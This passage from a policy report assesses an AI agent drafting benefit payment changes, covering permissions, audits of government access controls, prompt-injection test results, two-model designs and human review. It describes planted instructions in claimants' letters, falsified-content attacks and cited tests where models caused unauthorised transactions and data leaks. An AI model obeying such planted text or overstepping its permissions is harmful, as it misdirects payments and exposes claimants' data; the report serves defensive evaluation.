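Checking permissions is harder still when an agent combines data. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of an answer that an agent assembles from several sources, and whether the user is entitled to see it. For example, a caseworker may be allowed to know a claimant's address and, separately, the location of a women's refuge. Together, these could reveal that the claimant is fleeing violence, but a filter that checks one field at a time would approve both requests.

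The paper considers several existing standards. OAuth could carry the limited permissions, and a framework called SPIFFE gives programs cryptographic identities. Next Generation Access Control could supply attribute-based rules that change after an event, such as the case being closed. These standards can express most of the benefits agency's design, but engineers still have to choose the right rules.

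The initial project doesn't cover agents from outside an organisation. These are a likely problem for the benefits agency, because claimants may use their own AI assistants to report changes. NIST warns that an organisation may struggle to tell an agent from a person who has shared their password with it. The agency could then open a case and issue a credential based on a report the claimant never read.

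The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments. The NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the centre will now publish material and review feedback on a rolling basis, without a fixed comment period.

NIST uses the comments to explain five habits that weaken control over agents: sharing credentials, running agents in users' own accounts, giving them long-lasting keys, granting overly broad access and asking people to approve too many requests. Long-lasting keys are particularly dangerous because anyone who copies one can use it, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Newer methods make a program prove that it rightfully holds a credential, so a stolen copy is much less useful.

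NIST plans eventually to produce a practice guide with a working example built in its laboratory. Until then, agencies have standards and advice but no tested government design to copy. Neither the concept paper nor the joint guidance reports an experiment comparing agents with broad and narrow permissions. Narrow permissions reduce the number of files an agent can reach, but it is much less clear how often they would prevent harm in a real agency, or how often they would stop an agent from finishing legitimate work.

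### Do agencies enforce these rules on people?

An agency will probably enforce an agent's permissions with the same administrators, account systems and logs that it uses for staff. Recent US audits found serious gaps in all three.

The clearest example comes from the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which sent nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion in the 2025 financial year. GAO examined how the bureau controlled access for a second member of the Treasury's DOGE team, who had his own account and could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. Of 14 selected controls, the bureau had fully implemented five, partly implemented seven and failed to implement one. The remaining control did not apply because the team made no changes to the systems.

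On 31 January 2025, the bureau also mistakenly gave him permission to create, change and delete data in the Secure Payment System. The requester had amended the application several times, and its final entry asked for "read/write" access, which confused the administrator. The bureau had no process for comparing the access granted with the access approved. Staff corrected the error the next day, and GAO found no evidence of changes to the data.

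Other failures did have consequences. The employee emailed names and payment amounts for more than 350 people to two DOGE staff at another agency without approval or proper encryption. The bureau's leak-prevention software focused on messages sent outside the federal government, so it missed the email. Officials found the email only when they examined his laptop after he left. They had also let him use the payment systems before he completed security training or signed the rules of behaviour. Security staff assumed he had signed because he had a bureau laptop.

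Treasury OIG reached a more favourable overall conclusion in June 2026, finding the bureau's access and payment controls "generally adequate". Staff had followed the relevant procedures for granting and removing access for 19 of 20 users. The employee first used the Secure Payment System on 5 February, in a guided session, after the bureau had removed his write access. The inspector general did not count the mistake as a finding because the employee never used the extra permission.

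The two audits are compatible because GAO concentrated on one unusual user, while the inspector general looked at 20. Together, they suggest that the bureau's routine worked for most users but failed for someone who arrived outside the normal process with senior backing and changing access needs. An AI agent introduced as a priority project could easily be in the same position.

GAO treated the write-access mistake as a weakness even though it caused no harm, which is the right standard for an agent. The employee did not open the system for five days, but a benefits agent handling 1,600 cases a day could use a mistaken permission within minutes, whether or not it had detected the mistake. Before the agent starts work, the agency should therefore have a second person or an automated check compare the agent's actual permissions with the signed approval.

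#### Old accounts at the IRS

The IRS has had trouble removing access that people no longer need. Its Enterprise Data Platform combines records on more than 360 million individual taxpayers and 160 million businesses, which would make it a natural source for an agent. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) found that the platform had 14 approved accounts with elevated powers, none of which was in the system that IRS policy requires for controlling and recording such accounts. The IRS couldn't provide evidence that anyone had monitored them, and one account without approved access had logged in because of an administrative error.

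Some ordinary users also kept their access after the IRS had removed their permission. The permission system should have sent the platform team a notice to remove their accounts, but staff had not set up the notifications correctly. Some of these users logged in and could reach taxpayer data, though TIGTA found no unauthorised access to taxpayer records in the logs. The platform team found the accounts in its own review and removed them.

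Part of the cause was that the platform runs on a Treasury cloud with a separate user directory from the IRS's, so a change in one doesn't automatically appear in the other. The IRS must disable accounts after 90 days without use, but on this platform it depends on the Treasury to disable them, a process that runs monthly and takes another two weeks. An unused account could therefore stay open for about six weeks past the limit.

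A credential that expires after 15 minutes avoids this kind of delay because nobody has to send or act on a notification. But the service that issues the credentials must stop issuing them once the agency withdraws the agent's approval. If the agency records the withdrawal in one directory and the service relies on another, the service could keep issuing new 15-minute credentials indefinitely.

The same weakness appeared when large numbers of staff left. In June 2025, about 17,000 of the nearly 21,500 IRS employees on administrative leave still had access to the agency's network, and over 14,000 could use at least one sensitive system. They had accepted offers to resign and had no business need for access. GAO also found that the IRS did not consistently remove such employees' access to some systems. A smaller check covered 52 people who had used their own devices for work and left between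 February and July 2025. The IRS had failed to remove 23 of them from the own-device programme, according to MeriTalk. It removed them the day after the inspector general raised the problem and provided evidence that none had used the network after leaving.

These audits mostly found people with access they should not have had, and little evidence that they had misused it. That is reassuring about those employees, but less so about the controls. The IRS had already seen what one person with access could do. In 2023, a contractor for the agency admitted that he had taken tax return information on thousands of the country's wealthiest people from a database.

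#### Checking every request

The benefits agent needs a security model close to zero trust, in which software checks each request and no user or program is trusted automatically for being inside the network. US agencies had until September 2024 to meet several zero-trust goals. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Implementing Zero Trust Data Principles* (2026) reports that the IRS still rated itself at the lowest of four stages for five of eight data functions, including data access. The inspector general agreed with the ratings it reviewed, which did not include the one for data access.

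Labelling is a more immediate obstacle for an agent, because without reliable labels a gateway can't identify which of thousands of fields contain medical or other sensitive information. The IRS has software that can categorise data automatically, but it hasn't turned that function on because it has struggled to set the necessary policies. By October 2025 it had brought 41 of its 187 data repositories into the Enterprise Data Platform.

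The benefits agency can begin before it has labeled everything. For reports of a new job, the gateway could allow only the data already listed for that task. That would work for one narrow task, but not for an agent that answers general questions across the agency's databases.

Before launch, the agency can test its controls on a copy of the system. Staff should try every forbidden request in the table above, then withdraw the agent's permission in the main directory while the agent is working on a case. They should keep sending requests and time how long each database continues to answer.

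## Testing for manipulated inputs and error rates

Even with narrow permissions, the benefits agent may follow an instruction hidden in a letter or misread an honest claimant's payslip. The agency should measure how often each happens before the authorising official signs. It should test for the two failures separately, because an attacker looks for the agent's weaknesses while an honest claimant runs into them by chance.

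### How a letter becomes an instruction

An AI model receives the agency's instructions, the claimant's letter and the payslip together as one input. It usually distinguishes the instructions from the evidence, but nothing guarantees that it will. For example, a letter about a new job might include an instruction to leave the new wages out of the calculation. This is a prompt injection, and if the model follows it, the draft payment will be too high.

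*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, describes how testers measure this risk. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich, in which an agent has tools for jobs such as email and banking. Each test has a legitimate task, an instruction planted in something the agent will read, and a check on whether the agent followed that instruction. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent followed the planted instruction.

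For the benefits agent, the task would be to draft a payment after a claimant reports a new job. Testers would plant the instruction in the claimant's letter, and a program would check whether the draft left out the wages. They should also test the agent on each letter without the planted text, because an agent that rejects every letter has an attack success rate of zero but can't do the task.

### Who wrote the attacks?

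In January 2025, CAISI published results for an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they weren't designed for, so an outsider may not need to know much about an agency's system to attack it.

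That model is long out of date, but later results also depend heavily on who wrote the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Every model failed at least once, and the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

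In most of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. The benefits agency should worry most about this kind of attack, because a caseworker who read only the agent's summary would see nothing wrong.

The competition rates don't predict how often attacks would succeed in a real agency. Participants, unlike a claimant, could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. But the rates also include every failed attempt by inexperienced participants, which lowers them. In a separate Gray Swan benchmark that used only very strong attacks, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That is about nine times the model's rate in the competition.

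CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently more resistant to attack. It also reports that attacks which beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. An agency that switches to a cheaper model should therefore repeat its tests, even if the old model passed.

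### Results for models released in 2026

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and turns the best attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic published results in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document describing the model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared the same month. Both give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged across scenarios:

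| Model | Published by | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Anthropic | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |

These are large improvements, but the table isn't a strict ranking. The two companies used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and the Claude models without their specific protections against prompt injection. Both companies have since released newer models.

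The benchmark also replays attacks that people have already found. For a harder test, Anthropic had Gray Swan run an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained this attacker on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then built a stronger version, with longer training on more varied attacks. The results for Claude Fable 5.1 were:

| Attacker | Extra safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
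|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Older | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The extra safeguards check whatever the agent retrieves for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters but protected only two more scenarios completely. Anthropic considers this attacker much better placed than a real one, who wouldn't know the scenarios in advance and would risk detection over 200 attempts. That is a fair point, and the tests used coding tasks rather than benefits work. Still, an official who had seen only the first two rows would have been far too confident in the agent.

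The choice of attacker changed which model looked safer. The older attacker succeeded less often against Claude Opus 5 (2.68%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.26%). The stronger attacker succeeded 90.93% of the time against Opus 5, much more often than against Fable 5.1.

When a safety filter detects certain cyber security or biology content in a request to Fable 5.1, the service passes the request to an older Claude model. In the Fable 5.1 test, the stronger attacker succeeded only when this older model answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A letter about a new job should rarely trigger the filter, but the benefits agency should ask which models might answer its requests and test the complete service with the settings it will use.

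The risk also depends on how the agent operates the case system. An agent can call fixed functions such as "save draft", or it can look at a screen and click like a person. Agencies may be tempted to use the second method if their software is old and has no functions to call. On the September benchmark, none of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in scenarios with fixed functions, while the attack success rate for screen-based work was 4.1% over 15 attempts. In February 2026, the gap was much larger for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but on screen-based tasks the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

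### What repetition does to a small risk

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that they all fail. For example:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
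|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |

An agent that resists 98% of attacks has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts. These attempts might go unnoticed if 50 claimants each copied a letter from an online forum, although one claimant who sent 50 letters about new jobs would attract attention.

Repeated attack attempts aren't independent. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times on five planted tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had a 4.7% success rate for one attempt, and The Decoder gives measured rates of 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. Independent attempts would have produced rates of about 38% and 99%.

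The likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard targets. If four of CAISI's five tasks had eventually succeeded every time and the fifth never had, the average would have stopped rising at 80%. For the same reason, repeating a letter that the agent has already resisted is less likely to work than sending a new one.

A persistent attacker can also do better than the formula predicts by learning from each failure. He can practise on the same commercial model elsewhere and send the agency only the version that works, so limits on how many letters a claimant may send would not stop him. The formula is best used as a warning against relying on a single-attempt rate, and shouldn't replace a test with repeated, changing attacks.

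The total number of hostile letters matters as well. Suppose 1% (an invented figure) of the benefits agency's 400,000 yearly reports contained a planted instruction. About 80 would work each year at a success rate of 2%, and about four at 0.1%. Four overpaid claimants would be a modest loss, but a single letter that made a more powerful agent export the whole database would be a disaster. For this reason, CAISI recommends reporting results separately for each type of harm.

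### Keeping the letter away from the choice of action

Better training and scanning both lower the success rate of manipulated inputs. Developers can also design the software so that nothing written in a letter can determine which action the agent takes.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes one such arrangement, which uses two models. One plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values. For a report of a new job, the process might be:

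1. The claimant chooses "new job" from a menu on the website and attaches a letter and a payslip.
2. The planning model receives only the words "new job". It plans to extract the wages, compare them with the tax record, calculate the payment and save a draft.
3. The reading model takes the employer, start date and monthly pay from the documents.
4. Ordinary software checks that the pay is a plausible number, and the plan continues.

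If the letter contains an instruction to email the file to someone, the agent won't send it, because the plan has no step for sending email and the reading model has no tools. But the letter can still affect the values the reading model returns. For example, the model might return monthly pay of $450 instead of $1,450, and the draft would then be wrong even though the agent followed every step of the plan.

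Information-flow control deals with part of this problem. The software labels each value with its source and keeps the label as the value moves through the system. The benefits agency could then require the tax record or a caseworker to confirm any figure that came only from the claimant before it changes a payment.

False content can work better than an obvious command. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested text planted in documents that models used to produce compliance records. Against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, attempts to override the model's instructions succeeded 30% of the time, while attempts to falsify the content succeeded every time. The average success rate across all attack types was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. A forged payslip is even simpler, since it needs no instruction to the model, and it could fool a caseworker too. The best defence is to check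 the payslip's figure against another source.

The two-model design completes fewer tasks. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the 2025 paper that introduced a well-known version called CaMeL, reports that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with a provable security guarantee, against 84% for an agent with no such defence. If the benefits agency saw the same drop of seven percentage points, about 110 more of its 1,600 daily reports would go back to caseworkers. The actual drop could be larger or smaller, because the AgentDojo tasks differ greatly from benefits reports.

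Many of this design's problems arise with unusual letters. A claimant might choose "new job" and then mention in her letter that her son has moved out. A planner that never reads the letter can't add a step for the son's move, so the reading model should be able to return "other changes" and send the case to a caseworker. Designers often relax the rules to keep such a system usable, and *The LLMbda Calculus* says a reviewer should concentrate on those exceptions.

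An agency can also test what would happen if every defence inside the model failed. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) runs agents under seL4, an operating-system core that strictly limits what each program can reach. In one of its tests, a hostile script replaces the agent, as if an attacker had full control. The benefits agency could run the same test on its gateway. Whatever the script can read or change is the most that any letter could make the agent read or change, regardless of the attack success rate.

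### How many clean trials are enough?

Most wrong payments would probably come from letters that were not meant to deceive. To check for these errors, testers can count the mistakes in a random sample of past cases, but finding none is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

If an agent gets a proportion p of cases wrong, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, that chance is about 5%. So after n trials without a mistake, testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n.

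With no errors in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1%, which is still compatible with up to 400 wrong actions in the agency's 400,000 yearly reports. The agency would need 30,000 error-free trials to lower that to 40. One error in the original 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 630 wrong actions a year.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Running 300 cases ten times each gives 3,000 trials but covers only 300 situations. In Anthropic's September tests with full safeguards on, none of ten attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios succeeded against Fable 5.1. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.3%. If the ten attempts in each scenario always had the same outcome, it would be about 2.7%. Neither figure would apply to a new attack, because attackers don't choose their methods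 at random.

An overall error rate can also hide frequent errors in a small group. If self-employed people make up 2% of claimants, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them. Even if the agent handled all 60 correctly, it might still be wrong in up to 5% of cases among self-employed claimants overall. The agency should test extra cases from small groups with complicated incomes and report those results separately.

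The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If caseworkers get 2% of payments wrong, an agent with an error rate of 0.1% would be a great improvement. Many agencies don't know their own error rate for each type of report, so the agency should give caseworkers the same test cases as the agent.

Nobody appears to have published error rates for an agent handling changes of circumstances at a real benefits agency. The closest test in the two system cards is OpenAI's simulation of office work, with tools for email, project management and sales. The tasks included ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but each one had a safe solution.

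GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of these tests, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to ask the user before certain actions, its rate fell only to 3.0%. Its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its rate of data leaks stayed about the same (4.3% and 4.5%). OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so multiplying 3% by 400,000 would not give a reliable estimate. But telling the model to ask first didn't remove the problem, and a benefits agency also has many easily confused records, such as those of two claimants with the same name.

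### Right once or right every time

A claimant who reports a new job needs the agent to get that case right on the first try, and the agency needs it to do so across thousands of similar cases, whatever the layout of the payslip. Standard benchmark scores provide little evidence of whether it can.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers estimated how often a model answers a question correctly on one try, and how often it answers all four variants correctly on four tries each:

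| Model | One try | All 16 tries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Small differences in scores on one try become large when a single mistake counts as a failure. The scores don't give an error rate for payslips, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The models also had no tools, while the benefits agent could use a calculator.

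These failures weren't independent either. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a separate 97.8% chance of being right on each of 16 tries, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It managed 92.4% because it tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. Running this model twice and comparing the answers would therefore catch few of its mistakes, because it would often be wrong both times. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

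Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Reading text in images was among their weakest skills, though people found it easy. This is a concern for an agency that receives photographs of payslips. Many errors were small, such as a count that was off by one, but one wrong digit on a payslip can change the amount by hundreds of dollars.

Giving a model more time to reason does little to reduce this kind of error. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones. The benefits agency would probably gain more by asking claimants to type the figures from their payslips and sending any that don't match the photograph to a caseworker.

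People and models also tended to struggle with different questions. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. A caseworker is therefore well placed to catch a payslip that a model has misread, provided she opens the payslip itself. Her check isn't perfect, though, since the human volunteers were wrong about 9% of the time even on the questions in the final set.

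### Real, masked and invented records

The agency needs case files to test the agent. Real files expose claimants' medical and financial details to testers and perhaps to the company that runs the model. The security staff who objected to the Numident copy had advised against using any live data. The alternatives are masked records, which are real files with identifying details removed or replaced, and synthetic records, which describe people who don't exist.

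| Records | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Planted instructions, forbidden requests, rare cases with a known right answer | Say little about how often live cases go wrong |
| Masked | Missing pages, odd layouts and contradictions in real files | Masking can change the case, and may not hide who it concerns |
| Past real cases | The best estimate of the error rate before launch | Need strict privacy protection, and old decisions may be wrong |

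Synthetic files are the right choice for attack tests because nobody is hurt if an invented claimant's address leaks, and testers know exactly what the correct draft should contain. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* used synthetic documents to avoid confidentiality problems, but notes that they may not capture the complexity of real work. Test files can leave out problems their writer didn't think of. For example, a generated payslip is usually sharp and complete, while a real one may be a dark photograph with a thumb over the tax code.

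Masking keeps more of this mess but can distort the case. If the software shifts every date to protect a claimant, a job that started before a rule change may now start after it, which would change the correct payment. If it replaces each name separately, the name on the payslip may no longer match the one on the file. Free text is the hardest to mask, because a letter that mentions a rare illness and a small village can identify someone without naming them. The agency's privacy officials should therefore treat masked files as personal data unless they have good evidence that nobody could identify the claimants.

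For the final estimate of ordinary errors, the agency probably needs to test the agent on some real past cases, kept in an isolated copy that only a few testers can open. Two experienced caseworkers could each decide every case afresh, with a third settling any disagreement, and the agency could compare the agent's drafts with those decisions. It shouldn't rely on the original decisions for this comparison, because the agent would then lose marks for correcting caseworkers' mistakes and gain marks for repeating them.

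Ambiguous cases should stay in the test. *Humanity's First Exam* dropped 115 of 251 groups of questions, many because a question was unclear or the official answer was wrong. That makes sense for a benchmark with one correct answer per question, but a benefits agency can't discard an unclear letter. For some test cases, the correct result should therefore be that the agent stops and asks a caseworker.

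## Staged access, human approval and reversal

The benefits agency can widen the agent's access in stages to learn how it handles new letters and how carefully caseworkers read its drafts. Tests on past cases can't show either. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend this approach, and advise organisations to withdraw access when an agent fails.

### Five stages for the benefits agent

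| Stage | What the agent does | What justifies the next stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Drafts changes for closed cases in an isolated copy | It makes no more errors than caseworkers on the same cases | Engineers fix the fault and repeat the replay |
| Shadow running | Drafts changes for live cases, with no effect on them | It stays as accurate on current letters for at least a month | It fails on letters unlike those in the closed cases |
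| Read-only help | Finds and summarises evidence for a caseworker | Caseworkers make fewer errors with its help than without | Caseworkers repeat its mistakes |
| Drafting | Proposes a change for a caseworker to approve | Caseworkers catch most errors, and staff can stop the agent and repair its mistakes | Caseworkers approve drafts without opening the evidence |
| Limited automatic changes | Makes small increases in simple cases | Any wider limit needs a new decision | Errors exceed a set limit, or it discloses someone's data |

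In the replay, the agent must see only what the file contained on the day the report arrived. Otherwise it may use a page that was missing that day and that a caseworker later obtained by phone, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

Shadow running avoids this problem because nobody knows the outcome yet. Caseworkers decide each case as usual, without seeing the agent's draft. Staff who compare 200 randomly chosen drafts a day with the caseworkers' decisions will have 4,000 comparisons after 20 working days. When the two differ, a senior caseworker decides which is right without knowing which came from the agent. She also checks some cases where they agree, since both may be wrong. The agent reads live files at this stage, so the agency needs privacy and security approvals before starting.

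When an agent can only read records, the agency can choose at random which cases get a summary from it and compare caseworkers' errors with and without one. The agency should also track whether caseworkers keep using the agent. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial and a 14-week live pilot of a chatbot for benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles. The chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%, but usage tended to decline.

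Before the drafting stage, engineers need to check what else happens when the agent saves a draft. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical agent that is meant only to draft replies but also closes clients' cases, because the ticketing system closes a case automatically after certain actions.

The automatic stage could cover increases of up to $50 a month where the claimant's typed figures, the payslip and the tax record all agree. With a limit of 200 increases a day, monthly payments would rise by no more than $10,000 if every change in a day were wrong. Caseworkers would still handle reductions, because the matching rules require verification and notice. Each increase could also wait two working days before taking effect, while staff recheck 50 of that day's 200.

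Those rechecks would expose a sudden failure quickly. If 5% of the changes were wrong, staff would find two or three errors a day. A slow decline is much harder to detect. If the error rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, a week's sample would contain two or three errors instead of about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

When results cross the limits the authorising official has set, software outside the agent should automatically reduce the agent's access. A new model version would have to pass the replay again.

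### How often reviewers catch wrong recommendations

The closest evidence comes from caseworkers at nonprofit groups who help people apply for food stamps. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 of them on 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each. Most also saw chatbot suggestions, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. On the questions for which there was a wrong suggestion, caseworkers who saw no suggestion answered 38% correctly, while those who saw the wrong one answered 18.5% correctly. On the easiest questions, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers probably followed wrong suggestions on questions they would have got right alone.

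The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They also rejected correct suggestions. When at least 96% of the suggestions were right, caseworkers answered an average of 76% of questions correctly, compared with 49% without a chatbot. A caseworker with the file open should do better, because the participants weren't government eligibility staff, were asked not to look anything up, and spent about 37 seconds on each question.

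Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among a coding agent's ordinary requests for approval. Only 13.6% refused it, with a refusal rate of about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the agent, so it had a commercial reason to show that fewer interruptions are safe, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the decline over a session is a reason for concern at an agency whose caseworkers might each approve 80 drafts a day.

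Reviewers approve fewer unsafe actions when the approval screen gives them more context. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe actions with an ordinary prompt, and 24% when the screen showed the instructions, the relevant history and the combined consequence. The median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and approval of legitimate actions fell from 92% to 86%. A plain log of the same facts cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from organising it better could be chance.

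For the benefits agent, the screen should show the payslip beside the figure the agent took from it, along with the old and new payment amounts and the date the money will be sent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests also showing whether staff can recover from an action, so that reviewers can spend more time on irreversible ones.

Some evidence is more favourable to human review. Of 13 studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), four found no tendency to over-rely on the computer, and all four studied experts doing realistic work. Some groups also follow wrong advice less often than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US Military Academy cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public.

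Experience doesn't protect against every kind of error, though. In a European Commission experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one programmed to be fair.

None of these studies tested government caseworkers approving payment changes, so the benefits agency needs to measure how often its own caseworkers catch errors. It could plant 16 drafts with known errors each day, which would give 320 results in 20 working days. Software must prevent a planted draft from taking effect if a caseworker approves it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using known-wrong cases in training too. It also recommends making sure that overriding the system doesn't hurt reviewers' careers when managers count completed cases.

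### Eighty hours of review a day

At three minutes each, 1,600 drafts take 80 hours to review. That would require ten caseworkers reviewing for eight hours without a break, or 14 reviewing for a more realistic six hours. The three-minute average also depends on most cases being easy. If 1,400 drafts took two minutes each and 200 disputed ones took 20, the total would be 113 hours.

Suppose 1% of the drafts are wrong, or 16 a day, and caseworkers catch half. They would spend ten hours reviewing for each error they caught, and 2,000 wrong payments a year would still go through. If a better agent got only 0.1% of its drafts wrong, the same review would take 100 hours per error caught, and caseworkers would probably be less alert because they so rarely found an error.

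Reviewing every draft therefore makes most sense while the agent is new. Later, the agency could review only reductions, disputed cases and cases with conflicting evidence, plus a random sample of the rest to find unexpected problems. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) includes sampling and auditing as practical approaches. If caseworkers reviewed 400 risky drafts and 100 random ones for eight minutes each, they would need 67 hours, less than the original 80. But the other 1,100 changes would then be automatic, so the agency would have to raise its limit of 200 gradually.

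Ordinary software can recalculate every payment without getting tired, but it can't catch an error in data that it shares with the agent. A caseworker may miss the error too. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a Dutch benefits tool receives out-of-date information about a citizen. If the caseworker doesn't notice, the citizen loses benefits they are eligible for.

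### The Agriculture Department's objection

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). USDA's staff had fallen from 110,384 to 90,078 by mid-June 2025 (Clayton, 2025, *USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed*).

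Rojas would let agents run unattended only with minimal privileges, "a really good risk management framework", an analysis of the department's networks and a buffer zone to protect those networks. He also wanted continuous monitoring.

These conditions are sensible, but USDA was far from meeting the one on risk management. USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had started without an authority to operate. Officials had not updated any policies to cover AI. They agreed to the inspector general's recommendations and planned to complete them by the end of 2026. Many of the AI uses were probably simpler than agents, which makes the missing authorisations more worrying.

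Officials from other agencies described different approaches at the same event. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously. The National Institutes of Health is building shared infrastructure for applying policies and data rules, and the State Department teaches new diplomats which tools to use and how not to use them. These measures may prevent some mistakes, but none of them checks whether a particular claimant's payment is correct.

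Rojas is probably right that people can't carefully approve everything agents do, but an agency short of reviewers can also give the agent less work. If the benefits agent drafted 400 changes a day instead of 1,600, reviewing each one for three minutes would take 20 hours of staff time. The Government of Canada advises departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, how to staff it and how to deal with reviewers' fatigue.

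### What to prove before granting write access

Before the agent changes live records, the agency should prove that it can trace every change, stop the agent and repair the damage.

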